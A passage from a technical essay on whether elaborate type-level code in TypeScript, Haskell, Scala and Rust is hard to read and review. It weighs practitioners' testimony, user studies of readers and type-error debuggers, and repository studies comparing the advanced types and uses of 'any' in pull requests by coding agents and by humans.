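De Cotret answers this objection too, by considering how much harm an error does more than how often it occurs. De Cotret gladly accepts the complexity when extra type safety prevents something irreversible, such as a security hole or corrupted data, but would compromise and put the effort elsewhere when the company can recover from the error, such as losing the contents of a cache. An elaborate type can therefore be worthwhile even if the error it prevents is rare, provided that error could lose customers' money. By this rule, most of the critics' argument still applies to ordinary code, where a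 bug means a wrong label or a failed request that someone fixes the same day.

### Types that update themselves

In TypeScript, the most practical defence of computed types is that they save editing. Stefan Baumgartner, the author of the *TypeScript Cookbook*, calls them "low maintenance types" in *TypeScript: Low maintenance types*. The post describes a toy shop in which each toy has a `kind`, and a second type groups the toys by kind:

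```ts
type Toy = BoardGame | Puzzle | Doll;

type GroupedToys = {
  boardgame: Toy[];
  puzzle: Toy[];
  doll: Toy[];
};
```

When the shop starts selling video games, the programmer has to add `VideoGame` to `Toy`, and then also remember to add a `videogame` field to `GroupedToys` and spell it correctly. Baumgartner computes the second type from the first:

```ts
type GroupedToys = { [Kind in Toy["kind"]]: Toy[] };
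```

`Toy["kind"]` gives the `kind` of every member of the union, `"boardgame" | "puzzle" | "doll"`, and the mapped type makes one field for each. Adding `VideoGame` to `Toy` now updates `GroupedToys` automatically.

This reply also disputes the premise that the errors are rare or minor. Copies of the same information often stop matching, and the derived type makes that impossible. But a strict checker already catches many such omissions with the handwritten type. If `groups` has that type and the code reads `groups[toy.kind]`, the checker reports an error as soon as a toy can be a video game, because `groups` has no such field. In those cases the derived type saves the programmer some typing and an error message, a smaller benefit than it first seems. The benefit is smaller still when a coding agent makes the edits, since the agent can follow the checker's errors to each list that needs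 a new entry.

Baumgartner then takes the example two steps further, so that each group holds only its own kind of toy and the field names are plural. Combined into one definition, the result is:

```ts
type GroupedToys = {
  [Kind in Toy["kind"] as `${Kind}s`]: Extract<Toy, { kind: Kind }>[]
};
```

`Extract` is the opposite of `Exclude` and keeps the members of a union that match. For `"doll"` it picks `Doll` out of `Toy`, and the key becomes "dolls". The type evaluates to three fields: `boardgames`, `puzzles` and `dolls`, each with a list of the right kind. It is more accurate than the first version, but those three names no longer appear in it, so someone who searches the code for "dolls" won't find the definition. If the shop adds a kind called "toybox", the field will be "toyboxs", and code that uses any other spelling will fail type checking. A pull request that adds the new kind would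 show one changed line, which wouldn't include the odd field name.

The one-line mapped type seems worthwhile to most readers who know `keyof`, but the last version is harder to justify for three fields. Baumgartner doesn't recommend computing everything either. The post keeps `Toy` as an explicit list so that the union contains only actual toys, not something else that happens to have the same fields. The strategy chapter of Baumgartner's *TypeScript Cookbook* opens with low maintenance types and closes with a section called "Knowing When to Stop". In a 2025 conversation about the book, Kröner and Baumgartner discussed the advice that "less is more in TypeScript".

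### The principle of least power in Scala

Scala programmers had the same dispute in more general terms. Li Haoyi, who wrote several widely used Scala tools, argued in a post on Scala style that programmers should follow the principle of least power and choose the least powerful solution that works. Tim Berners-Lee had proposed the principle for choosing between computer languages, and Li applied it to choices within one. A restricted solution can do only a few things, so a reader can work out what it does.

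Li observes that Python and Ruby users find their code easy to read but hard to change safely. Scala users complain that code is confusing and the compiler slow, but the compiler guides them through changes. Li concludes that Scala programmers should leave out flexibility that nobody needs yet and rely on the compiler to help them add it later. For example, a function that uses only one number from an object should take just that number. The reader then sees at once what the function depends on, and if it later needs more, the compiler will flag every call that has to change.

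Li says almost nothing about type-level programming, except to predict that people from the "Type-level" camp will disagree with some of the guidelines. The principle can apply either to the language a type is written in or to the values the type allows, so it doesn't clearly count against elaborate types. `Paths` is written in a very powerful language, which makes its definition hard to read. But an argument of type `Paths<Order>` is less powerful than a plain `string` because it allows only three values, so a reader of the call can assume more about it. Li's advice therefore supports the plain type for someone reading the definition and the elaborate one for someone reading code that uses it.

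Scala's creator, Martin Odersky, adopted the principle in *Lean Scala* (2024), which warns that an expressive language can encourage over-abstraction. He advised using implicit conversions and macros only when simpler constructs won't do, but praised Scala's type system and implicit parameters. He also predicted that models would tend to write old Scala 2 patterns because their training data contained so many of them.

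David Walend, in *Bounding Complexity in Scala Projects*, replied to Li that complexity isn't an enemy. For Walend, a project's ability to handle it is a scarce resource, and Scala lets each project decide how much to spend. Walend maintains a Scala library with which children aged 9 to 13 program Lego robots. It has types for units such as degrees and seconds, but the children have to strip the units off before doing arithmetic and put them back afterwards:

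```scala
val speed = (Robot.speed.v * (toGo.v / 90)).degreesPerSecond
```

Walend has worked out how to make the type system track units, so that degrees divided by seconds would give degrees per second. The children's code would get simpler and the checker would find mixed-up units, but future contributors would have to learn the type-level arithmetic in the library. Walend is "of two minds" about the change and has put off the decision, which makes this a qualified defence of type-heavy libraries.

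### Library authors and application authors

Callers and contributors read different code, and much of the disagreement disappears once the two groups are considered separately. A library author writes an elaborate type once, and thousands of people may call the function without opening the definition, so even a small gain at each use site can add up to more than the author's effort. Inside one application, the same type has a few dozen use sites at most, and the people who call the function also have to maintain the type.

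The two sides are close on hiding complexity behind a simple interface. Li's example of the best kind of interface is a function with a two-line signature, a five-line comment and "500 lines of crazy code" behind it. De Cotret describes a permission system at Bitnomial that looks straightforward to the engineers who use it but relies on advanced type-level techniques internally. Ian Duncan (2026) writes about production engineering at the company Mercury in *A Couple Million Lines of Haskell*. Duncan considers dangerous things, including type-level machinery, tolerable when they are "fenced in, carefully exposed, and hard to misuse".

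TypeScript library authors have a further excuse for elaborate types, because the JavaScript they describe often exists already. If they give an awkward function a simpler type, the function behaves the same way, and mistakes the checker would have caught show up when the program runs. Application authors can usually avoid the problem by replacing the awkward function with two plain ones.

The arrangement fails when users have to deal with the library's complex types themselves. A user of servant who makes a small mistake may get an error message about the library's internal types, and then it is the user who has Fithian's "massive headache". Application programmers can run into error TS2589 in the same way. Users face this complexity at a bad time, when something has already gone wrong.

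Most of the critics' examples come from application code. When a pull request adds an elaborate type to an application, the reviewer has to do a library maintainer's work, even if the type is in a separate `utils` file, but the type has too few users to justify that work.

### How far to trust the testimony

The concessions are the most convincing part of this testimony, because people had no obvious reason to invent them. Fithian defends fancy types but complains about their error messages. De Cotret uses them every day and says it isn't always clear whether they reduce the overall mental load. Sampellegrini, a critic, grants that they make code somewhat safer. People who work with such types do run into difficulties, then, and they fairly consistently report them in learning the codebase and understanding errors.

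None of these developers measured the effects they describe. Karpov calls the evidence from consulting "anecdata", and Sampellegrini contrasts four hours with ten minutes for rhetorical effect, not as actual timings. Parsons, who has worked with millions of lines of Haskell, writes that studies of developer productivity exist and that "all of them are bad", which leaves only experience to argue from. Some of the advice doesn't rest on direct experience. In Serokell's *Haskell in Production*, an interviewee from Mercury discourages companies from building on the more advanced Haskell libraries for managing side effects, but admits in the same answer to not being very familiar with them.

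It's also hard to know whose experience is typical. Parsons and Karpov both think Haskell attracts people who enjoy novelty, and such people may write more elaborate types and read them more easily. A consultant probably sees a larger share of troubled projects than most developers do. FP Complete sold Haskell consulting and wanted companies to see the language as safe, and de Cotret leads a foundation that promotes it. Teams that used elaborate types without trouble, or never missed them, had little reason to write about it.

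Even experts can disagree about the same library. Sandy Maguire wrote *Thinking with Types*, a book on Haskell's type-level techniques, and created Polysemy, a library in which a function's type lists the outside actions, or effects, it may perform, such as using the network. In episode 64 of *Haskell Interlude* (2025), Maguire, who no longer uses Polysemy, described production code with about 50 effects in which bugs were "impossible to debug". Maguire mainly blamed the way a program's behaviour depended on the order in which its author combined the effects, which is a problem with the abstraction more than with the readability of its types. The interviewer, Mike Sperber, had just mentioned using Polysemy in nearly all of his company's Haskell projects.

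## Experiments with human readers

Java gives researchers a convenient way to test whether more precise types help people, because a programmer can declare the same list in either of two ways:

```java
List users;         // raw type: a list of anything
List<User> users;   // generic type: a list of users
```

Java added generic types in version 1.5, and the compiler still accepts the older raw types, so researchers can write one program in two versions that differ only in their types. Hoppe and Hanenberg did this in an experiment. In *An Empirical Comparison of Static and Dynamic Type Systems on API Usage*, Petersen, Hanenberg and Robbes (2014) list it among eight experiments that their group had run on types and development time.

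Generic types helped people use an unfamiliar library that had no documentation, but made a hierarchy of classes harder to extend. They made no difference to the time people took to fix type errors. The first result is easy to explain, since callers can see from `List<User>` what belongs in the list, whereas with `List` they have to find out from other code. The hierarchy was probably harder to extend because anyone who adds a class has to work within the type parameters that its author chose, or change them. Parsons gave Haskell programmers a similar warning, that safety features can get in the way when requirements change.

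This split is more useful than a single verdict on generics because generics can help callers while making the code harder for maintainers, as in the dispute between library authors and application authors. A reviewer may be in either position, depending on whether the pull request calls a generic function or changes the hierarchy. The result on type errors covers only the time spent fixing them, not how many errors people would have missed without the generic types.

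Shape of Code's *Evidence for the benefits of strong typing, where is it?* (2014) reanalyzes the data from this experiment. In the reanalysis, the choice between generic and raw types had significant effects only in combination with other variables, such as the task or the order in which people used the two versions, which fits the split result. In this experiment and the others that the post covers, any effects of the types were small compared with the large differences between participants. The post's author, who believes that strong typing is useful, suspects that testing students on short tasks hides some of the benefit.

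### Nested type parameters

`List<User>` is a much simpler type than `Paths<Order>`. An earlier experiment in the series came a little closer to testing types like the latter. In *Static Type Systems (Sometimes) have a Positive Impact on the Usability*, Mayer, Hanenberg and colleagues (2012) gave students five short tasks with an unfamiliar library of 35 classes and analysed the results from 27 students. Each student did the tasks once in Java and once in Groovy, a related language that served as Java without type declarations. The library had no documentation, and the students worked in a plain text editor.

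Two of the tasks involved generic types. In the harder one, students had to add a node to a tree, and the Java version required a value of this type:

```java
Pair<TreeNodeIdentifier, IdentifiedSequence<TreeNodeIdentifier>>
```

Each pair holds a node's name and a sequence that can hold further pairs, forming a tree. The Java students could read this structure from the declarations, while the Groovy students had to work it out from the library's code or error messages. Students were faster in Java on this task. They were faster in Groovy on the other task with generic types, which involved a `Graph<TreeViewNode, Edge<TreeViewNode>>`. Mayer and colleagues suggest that the generic types may have confused the Java students there, who possibly spent time on the type parameters without learning anything they needed.

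That explanation is plausible, but students were also faster in Groovy on a task whose types had no parameters, which gives a reason to doubt it. Mayer and colleagues suggest that, on that task, the Java students stopped to read class definitions while the Groovy students found the answer sooner by trial and error. The same habit could explain the result on the graph task. The Java students opened fewer files on it than the Groovy students did but still took longer, as one would expect if they read each file more closely.

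The comparisons for single tasks are also fairly weak, because everyone solved each task twice and practice favoured whichever language came second. Only the group that used Java second was significantly faster in Java on the tree task (p = .03), and only the group that used Groovy second was significantly faster in Groovy on the graph task (p = .01). Mayer and colleagues reason that the effects of practice and language cancelled out in the other groups. The first round is better evidence because nobody had practised yet. In that round, the language made no significant overall difference (p > .90), but its effect varied significantly with the task (p < .025). So types helped with some tasks and hindered others, although it's less certain that complexity was the reason.

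Even the tree type is long but not elaborate in the sense used here, because readers can see its parts and don't have to evaluate a loop or a branch to understand it. The experiment supports types that show a complicated structure directly, unlike `Paths`, which readers have to evaluate in their heads or in an editor before they can see the structure.

### Whether programmers read the types

More of the results concern plain types as documentation. *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability* (Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues, 2013), a follow-up with 33 participants, found that types helped people use undocumented code and fix type errors. Types made no significant difference to how long people took to fix semantic errors, which are mistakes in the program's behavior that the type checker can't detect. Petersen and colleagues then gave participants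 documentation, natural variable names and Eclipse, a full programming environment. Types still helped them use an unfamiliar library, so the earlier benefit wasn't just a result of working in a bare text editor.

Of these results, the one on semantic errors is the most relevant to code review, because code in a pull request has usually passed the type checker and most of its remaining faults are semantic. Advocates of elaborate types would reply that such types turn some semantic errors into type errors, as `Paths` does with a misspelt path. Neither experiment tested this, because participants didn't choose between a weaker and a stronger type for the same argument.

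Documentation can also mislead. Spiza and Hanenberg had 20 participants use a library whose type names the compiler did not check, and *Literature review on the benefits of static types* quotes their summary. Correct type names helped even without checking, but a single wrong name slowed people down compared with having no type names at all. A checker would catch most such wrong names, but not a type that its author got wrong, such as the version of `Paths` that lists "tags.push" as a valid path. A reader who trusted that type could lose time in the same way.

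All of this assumes that people read the types. Flint, Dyer and Sharif (2026) tested this in *Do Developers Read Type Information?* by tracking programmers' eyes as they read TypeScript. They describe it as the first known study of how annotations affect reading. They recruited 26 people and could analyse data from 22. Each participant summarised four files and looked for a bug in four others. Every file had two versions, one with annotations wherever TypeScript allows them and one with none, and each participant saw only one version. The researchers measured how often and for how long participants looked at lines containing a declaration or an annotation, and how often they went back to those lines.

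Annotations made no significant difference to any of these measures, though the summarising tasks came closest (p = .07). Participants rarely looked at these lines in either version, and any differences came mainly from which file they were reading. Annotations didn't make the answers more accurate either. Participants correctly summarised 28 of 44 annotated files and 28 of 44 unannotated ones (p = 1). They picked the line with the bug in 9 of 44 annotated files and 12 of 44 unannotated ones (p = .62).

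Yet 23 participants called annotations helpful for understanding code, a count that must include at least one person whose eye data the researchers couldn't use. To reconcile the two findings, Flint and colleagues suggest that people may take in an annotation at a glance or from the corner of the eye, too quickly for the tracker to register. Alternatively, people may value annotations mainly for what their editors do with them, or may be wrong about how they read. Whichever is true, developers' statements that types help them read code are not good evidence of how they read it.

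The study has several limits. Most participants were students, and 10 of the 22 rated themselves inexperienced or very inexperienced with TypeScript. The files they summarised were short, at 39 to 95 lines. The four files with bugs ran from 51 to 594 lines. Two of these were so hard that only one participant found the right line in either of them, so annotations had little chance to help. The study also didn't test elaborate types. A reader who skips the annotation in `name: string` misses almost nothing, because the variable name already implies the type, but `Paths<Order>` contains information that a good variable name can't replace.

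If reviewers skim elaborate types as these participants apparently skimmed simple ones, the hazard is that they approve a type without knowing what it allows, rather than the lost time that developers complain about.

### Debuggers for type errors

Programmers can't easily skip a type once the checker reports an error in it. User studies of type-error debuggers give some idea of how hard these errors are and how much of the difficulty better tools can remove.

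Fu, Dwyer and colleagues (2023), in *ChameleonIDE*, describe a debugger for type errors in Haskell. Compilers usually blame one place in the code, although several places may have contributed to the conflict:

```haskell
x :: String
x = y
y = 3
```

The mistake could be the declaration of `x` as text, the use of `y` or the number 3. ChameleonIDE highlights every place that contributes to the type conflict, using colour to show which of the two types each place supports. In a later version, programmers can also step through the reasoning, much as they would step through a running program.

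In the first of three studies, participants fixed errors in eight small exercises, and ChameleonIDE made a significant difference only on the eighth, which was longer and used more language features. The second study used code based on popular Haskell projects, and participants fixed errors significantly faster with ChameleonIDE than with the standard compiler's messages (t(23) = −3.86, p < .001). In the third study everyone had ChameleonIDE, and those who used its interactive features generally finished sooner than those who only read the output. The gap was widest on the last task, which was the longest and had deeply nested type definitions. But participants chose how much to use the features, so the faster ones may just have been better programmers.

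Each study drew hundreds of unpaid, unsupervised volunteers, but many quit before finishing, especially in the second study. The statistic for that study corresponds to only 24 pairs of measurements. Those who finished were probably more skilled or more patient than those who quit. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that even the harder tasks were simpler than production code.

Rust offers a tougher test. A Rust trait is a set of operations that a type may support, and the compiler searches through rules to establish whether a given type supports it, much as Scala's compiler searches for `given` values. Library authors use this search to compute with types. Bevy, a library for writing games, uses it to decide which functions the game may run:

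```rust
fn run_timer(mut timer: Timer)         { timer.0 += 1; }  // rejected
fn run_timer(mut timer: ResMut<Timer>) { timer.0 += 1; }  // accepted
```

A Rust function that takes a `Timer` parameter is valid on its own, but the compiler rejects it when the programmer adds it to a Bevy game, because Bevy requires the `ResMut` wrapper around shared data. The error message identifies the function but not `Timer` as the problem. A function can meet Bevy's requirements in more than one way, and the message leaves out everything after the point where the compiler's search branches. Gray, Crichton and Krishnamurthi measured these searches in 17 programs with hard trait errors (*An Interactive Debugger for Rust Trait Errors*, 2025). The median search had 2,554 steps and the largest had 36,794, too many to print in full in an error message.

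Their debugger, Argus, displays the search as a tree that the programmer can unfold from either end, starting with the failures most likely to be the cause. They tested it with 25 Rust programmers, who had a median of 11 years' programming experience and three years of Rust. Each programmer had up to ten minutes for each of four errors, two with Argus and two without, which makes 50 attempts each way:

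| | With Argus | Without Argus |
|---|---|---|
| Found the cause | 42 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Fixed the error | 25 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Median time to find the cause | 3 min 3 s | 9 min 58 s |
| Median time to fix the error | 8 min 7 s | 10 min (the limit) |

The right-hand column is probably the most direct measurement of the hazard in these experiments. The tasks averaged about 62 lines of application code, and the programmers could use search engines and AI chatbots, but they still failed to find the cause in 31 of 50 attempts. The researchers chose mistakes known to produce obscure messages, so the figure doesn't describe Rust errors in general. They also didn't test a version of the tasks with simpler types for comparison. The sessions took place in autumn 2024, and a programmer who gave the same error to a current model might do much better.

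Argus more than doubled the number of causes found, but its effect on fixes was smaller and less certain (p = .07 on a simple test, p = .03 on one that allows for differences between participants). In 17 attempts with Argus, people found the cause but failed to fix it, compared with 3 attempts without Argus. Some of them may have run out of time. Gray and colleagues also point out that a fix requires knowledge of the library. A programmer who knows that `Timer` is the wrong kind of parameter still has to choose from about 30 other kinds in Bevy. Some participants felt overwhelmed by the extra information, and it led some to investigate things that weren't wrong.

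Better tools therefore shorten the search for a cause, but much of the difficulty remains. How much they shorten it is disputed. Gray and colleagues describe ChameleonIDE's measured effects as extremely small, but a t value of 3.86 from 24 pairs corresponds to a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which most researchers would call large. Gray and colleagues may be referring to the time saved, since the most active users in the third study finished a task only about 18 to 31 seconds sooner than the least active.

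Both debuggers start from an error, so they would not help a reviewer with a pull request that passes the type checker. For example, if someone adds `tags: string[]` to `Order` and `Paths` begins to accept "tags.push", neither kind of tool would have an error to explain.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments asked people to read or review a mapped type, a conditional type or a type family. None used dependent types, which can mention ordinary values, as in "a list of exactly n numbers". The Rust programmers came closest because they dealt with the consequences of elaborate types, but as library users looking at an error. The experiments therefore did not test the central claim about readability, that reviewers understand elaborate types more slowly or less accurately than the alternatives.

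A suitable experiment would give reviewers the same pull request in several versions. In each version, a function could look up a value in an order by its path, with the path declared as a plain `string`, a handwritten union (`"id" | "user" | "user.name"`) or `Paths<Order>`. The pull request would add the `tags` field, and some copies would contain a planted fault, either in the type or in the code that uses it. Reviewers would accept or reject the change and give their reasons. They would then say which of ten strings the function accepts, to test whether they had understood the type or only skimmed it.

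Review time alone would be misleading, because a reviewer who ignores the type finishes first. The researchers would have to count the faults that reviewers missed and credit each version with the faults the type checker had already caught. Otherwise, the plain `string` version would look better than it is. They would also need to vary whether the pull request includes the definition of `Paths` or only a call that relies on it. Some reviewers should see the change as text on a web page and others in an editor that can display the computed union, since that display might remove most of the difference between the versions.

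The earlier studies suggest that participants should be working programmers who already use TypeScript. Each should review every version, because people differ so much, and the code and order should vary, because practice has such a strong effect. The study would also have to be larger than those by Flint and colleagues, who had 44 readings of each kind, and Gray and colleagues, who had 50 attempts. If 60% of reviewers noticed a fault with the plain type and 40% noticed it with the elaborate one, researchers would need nearly 100 reviews of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat fewer if people who do well on one version also tend to do well on the other.

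## Repository data on the types that agents write

No experiment has measured how well reviewers read elaborate types, but researchers can count how often agents write them. GitHub holds hundreds of thousands of pull requests identifiable as the work of coding agents. Researchers would need to compare the count with a baseline from human-written code, because people were writing mapped and conditional types for years before agents were.

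### What people write

*TypeScript's Evolution* (Scarsbrook, Utting and Ko, 2023) tracked the use of 13 features that Microsoft added to TypeScript between 2020 and 2022 in 454 popular repositories. Three of the features are mainly useful for type-level programming: template literal types, which `Paths` relies on; key remapping, which gave `GroupedToys` its plural names; and constraints on the types that a conditional type extracts with `infer`.

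Template literal types and key remapping each reached more than 20 repositories within a year, which put them in the faster-growing group. The `infer` feature fell in the slower group, although the data end only seven months after its release. Twenty repositories is about 4% of the 454 studied, even though a single appearance in any file on any branch, including tests, was enough to count. Adoption grew steadily, without an early rush, which Scarsbrook and colleagues take to mean that very few projects need any given new feature. They have no figures for ordinary mapped and conditional types, which are older than the period they studied.

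Ready-made types are much more common. `ReturnType`, from TypeScript's standard library, is a conditional type that extracts the type of a function's result, and `Parameters` does the same for its arguments. He, Jia and Rompf (2026), in *Let Functions Speak*, report that `ReturnType` appears in 88 of the 100 most-starred TypeScript repositories and `Parameters` in 82. A typical use is very easy to read:

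```ts
type Timer = ReturnType<typeof setTimeout>;
```

Browsers and servers represent a timer differently, and this line gives whichever type applies. About 76% of the `ReturnType` matches and 54% of the `Parameters` matches refer to a specific function in this way. An AI agent counted these matches, and He and colleagues advise against trusting the numbers without further validation. The agent searched in March 2026, when other agents had probably written some of the code in these repositories, so the counts aren't a purely human baseline.

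The best data on who writes elaborate types and who only uses them comes from Scala. For *Scala Implicits Are Everywhere*, Křikava, Miller and Vitek (2019) compiled 7,280 projects and recorded every place where the compiler had filled in an implicit value or conversion. They found that 98.2% of the projects used implicits and 78.2% declared their own. Most of this is routine, such as passing the same settings to many functions.

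One pattern, the type proof, comes closer to type-level programming. It is a parameter whose only purpose is to make the compiler check that two types are related. Scala's `flatten`, which joins a list of lists into one list, has such a parameter, so the compiler accepts `List(List(1)).flatten` but rejects `List(1).flatten`, because a number isn't a list. Apart from Scala itself and related projects, only 270 projects declared functions with type proofs. Among large applications, 5% declared such a function and 61% called one.

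People often use elaborate types but seldom define them, much as one would expect if library authors define such types and application authors use them. A fair comparison with agents has to measure use and definition separately.

### How the main study chose its pull requests

The only direct comparison is *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026). It uses data from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a collection of 932,791 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The study started from 5,080 human pull requests and a curated AIDev subset of 33,596 agent pull requests from repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars.

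They then looked for type-related changes in two stages. The first used regular expressions, or text-matching patterns. A pull request passed if it changed an ordinary TypeScript file and either its changed lines contained type syntax or its title or description had a word such as "generic" or "nullable". Extra rules removed false matches, such as the HTML attribute `type="button"`. In the second stage, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o classified whether the change involved types, based on the description and the code, and a second GPT-4o agent checked that decision.

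| | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 33,596 | 5,080 |
| After regular expressions | 1,083 | 655 |
| After GPT-4o | 545 | 269 |

To test the filters, two researchers labelled 50 TypeScript pull requests by hand. The regular expressions found 85% of the relevant ones, and GPT-4o then made no mistakes. With 50 or fewer examples, its true error rate could still be several percent.

The filters kept 5.3% of the human pull requests but only 1.6% of the agents'. The difference may reflect a different mix of programming languages, because the agents' percentage is based on all 33,596 pull requests in the curated subset, not just the TypeScript ones. Either way, the filtered results describe type-related changes, not the code that agents usually write.

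### More kinds of features, and more `any`

Human pull requests used an average of 2.66 different advanced type features. The agents' averages ranged from 5.50 for OpenAI Codex to 6.74 for Claude Code. Lee and colleagues report a difference of 1.45 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is very large by the usual conventions. Their p-value, below 0.000055, is strangely high for such a large difference across 814 pull requests, so the test may have used fewer observations.

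The five agents are close to each other and all far from the human average. That result is more interesting than Claude Code's first place, which doesn't mean much because Claude Code contributed only 459 of the 33,596 pull requests before filtering.

Agents also added `any` more often, averaging 2.16 per pull request against 0.24 for humans. Lee and colleagues describe agents as nine times more likely to introduce `any`, but nine is the ratio of these averages, and a few pull requests with many `any`s can produce it. The effect size suggests that this happened, because a d of 0.32 implies a standard deviation of about 6, nearly three times the agents' average. The numbers would be roughly the same if one agent pull request in ten added about 20 `any`s and the other nine added none. The typical agent pull request may therefore add about as many `any`s as the typical human one.

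The agents differed more in their use of `any` than in the variety of type features they used. Cursor added 2.46 uses of `any` for each one it removed and OpenAI Codex added 2.34, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added. A finished pull request doesn't record what the agent tried first, so testing models is a better way to find out why an agent picks an escape hatch such as `any`.

It's also unclear how much harm the extra `any`s do. *To Type or Not to Type?* (Bogner and Merkel, 2022) compared 305 TypeScript applications and found that those with more `any`s tended to have more code smells (patterns that suggest poor design), more complex code and slower bug fixes. These correlations were weak (0.17 to 0.26), and the use of `any` was not significantly correlated with the share of commits that fixed bugs.

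Nor is `any` always an alternative to an elaborate type. Sometimes the elaborate type needs it:

```ts
function logged<F extends (...args: any[]) => any>(fn: F) {
  return (...args: Parameters<F>): ReturnType<F> => {
    console.log(args);
    return fn(...args);
  };
}
```

This function wraps another so that each call prints its arguments, and the wrapper keeps the original's argument and result types. Its bound uses `any` twice because TypeScript rejects the call to `fn` when the bound uses the safer `never` and `unknown`. In the chat application Rocket.Chat, the agent used by He and colleagues found 40 generic declarations that apply `Parameters` or `ReturnType` to a type parameter, and 34 of them have an `any` in the bound. An agent that adds `logged` to a project raises both the `any` count and the feature count, even though it was trying to preserve types.

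### What the feature count measures

The number of different features is a poor guide to how much a reader has to evaluate. Consider a pull request that adds these lines:

```ts
const user = data as User;            // type assertion
const size = user.email!.length;      // non-null assertion
type Draft = Partial<User>;           // ready-made mapped type
type Id = User["id"];                 // indexed access
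type Field = keyof User;              // keyof
function last<T>(items: T[]) {        // generic function
  return items[items.length - 1];
}
```

They use about six features, depending on how one counts, and anyone who knows TypeScript would understand them all easily. `Paths` also uses about six: a type parameter, a conditional type, a mapped type, `keyof`, a template literal type and an indexed access. The two changes would get about the same score. A pull request with ten types like `Paths` would score no higher, because each feature counts once however often it appears and however deeply the author nests it.

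The example also shows the effect of counting escape hatches as features. Lee and colleagues include type assertions and non-null assertions, which are rarely hard to read. If those are the only two escape hatches on the list, they can account for at most two features of the gap between humans and agents, which is about three features per pull request. Agents were also ahead of humans on every construct the study examined, so some of the gap probably comes from features such as mapped and conditional types.

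The data may also undercount the types that matter most here. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their regular expressions, which don't parse the structure of code, may miss deeply nested generic types.

Size could explain part of the gap, because a change that touches more code has more chances to use each feature at least once, and Lee and colleagues report no adjustment for size. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared merged pull requests from the same dataset, but its results on size are mixed. According to its text, human pull requests change more lines, touch more files and often have more commits. Yet its reported totals (440,295 commits in 24,014 agent pull requests and 23,242 in 5,081 human ones) work out to about 18 commits per agent pull request and fewer than 5 per human one. A few enormous agent pull requests could be raising the average, or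 the two totals may count different things.

Adjusting for size would widen the gap if human pull requests are larger, because agents would then be fitting more kinds of features into less code, and would narrow it if agents' pull requests are larger. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared equal samples of 2,275 merged agent and human pull requests and found that most differences, including those in the scope of the changes, were small in practice. The study covered Python projects, but its result makes it less likely that size alone could double the number of features.

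Agents and humans also do different kinds of work. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), an earlier paper on the dataset, classified pull requests by task. New features made up 49.5% of Claude Code's pull requests and 41.7% of Cursor's, but 29.4% of the human ones. Chores and changes to the build system made up 22% of the human pull requests, compared with 4% to 8% for each agent. New features tend to need new types, while an update to a library's version number doesn't. The filters removed many of the pull requests with no types in them, but a human's correction to one annotation and an agent's new page can both pass.

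The agent and human pull requests may not come from the same projects. In the 2025 paper, Li and colleagues drew the human pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars. The dataset has since gained many more agent pull requests, from repositories with as few as 100 stars, but it still has the same 6,618 human ones. Smaller projects may have looser rules about types, whoever writes the code.

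Finally, Lee and colleagues left out whether the user or the project had asked for type safety, so their results can't show whether agents write more advanced types under a strict checker. An agent that added a conditional type might have needed it to clear an error or might have copied the style of the file it was editing.

### Whether projects accept these changes

Lee and colleagues report that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' type-related pull requests but only 25.3% of the human ones. They call this surprising and suggest that repositories may be accumulating technical debt. If so, that would be worrying for anyone who relies on review to keep out illegible types.

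The rejection rates in the same paper suggest a different reading. Projects rejected 42.6% of the agent pull requests and 2.6% of the human ones. The remainder, which projects had neither accepted nor rejected, comes to 11.6% for agents and 72.1% for humans. Lee and colleagues don't calculate acceptance among the decided pull requests, but it follows from their percentages:

- agents: 45.8 / (45.8 + 42.6) = about 52%
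- humans: 25.3 / (25.3 + 2.6) = about 91%

On this calculation humans come out well ahead, although their figure rests on only about 75 decided pull requests.

Other data suggest that projects didn't leave nearly three-quarters of human pull requests undecided, which would have been odd. In the table, the feature counts and the acceptance rates for type-related changes come from Lee and colleagues. The last column gives the acceptance rates that Li and colleagues found in 2025 for changes of all kinds.

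| | Different features | Accepted, type-related | Accepted, all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6.74 | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Cursor | 5.96 | 50.6% | 51.4% |
| Devin | 5.79 | 42.4% | 48.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 5.57 | 33.0% | 38.2% |
| OpenAI Codex | 5.50 | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Human | 2.66 | 25.3% | 76.8% |

Each agent's rate is 1 to 7 points lower for type-related changes, while the human rate is more than 51 points lower. An error in the human data seems a much more likely explanation than maintainers being very slow to decide on type changes by people but not on similar ones by agents. *On Autopilot?* (2026), which used a different sample, reports merge rates of 78% to 90% for human pull requests, depending on how much of the project's code the contributor already owned.

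Ogenrwot and Businge kept only merged human pull requests with complete data and had 5,081 left, while Lee and colleagues started from 5,080. If the near match isn't a coincidence, projects had merged nearly all of the human pull requests that Lee and colleagues started with, and neither 25% nor 91% is informative. The reported chi-squared value (27.52) and effect size (0.32) also imply a sample of about 270 pull requests, but the two groups add up to 814.

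The claim that projects prefer the agents' type changes therefore deserves almost no weight. The figures for the agents themselves look more reliable, and they show no clear link between the variety of features an agent used and its acceptance rate. OpenAI Codex used the fewest kinds of features and had the highest acceptance rate, but GitHub Copilot used almost as few and had the lowest.

Even a correct acceptance rate would be weak evidence that people can read the types. In the 2025 data, 58% of agent pull requests and 75% of human ones had no recorded review, and projects merged half of the accepted OpenAI Codex pull requests within 18 minutes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that, among agent pull requests that were reviewed, AI reviewers alone handled 58%, people and AI together 34%, and people alone 8%. People alone handled 25% of the reviewed human pull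 requests. These figures understate human attention because maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, but a merge doesn't show that a person understood the types.

### Newer models and better measures

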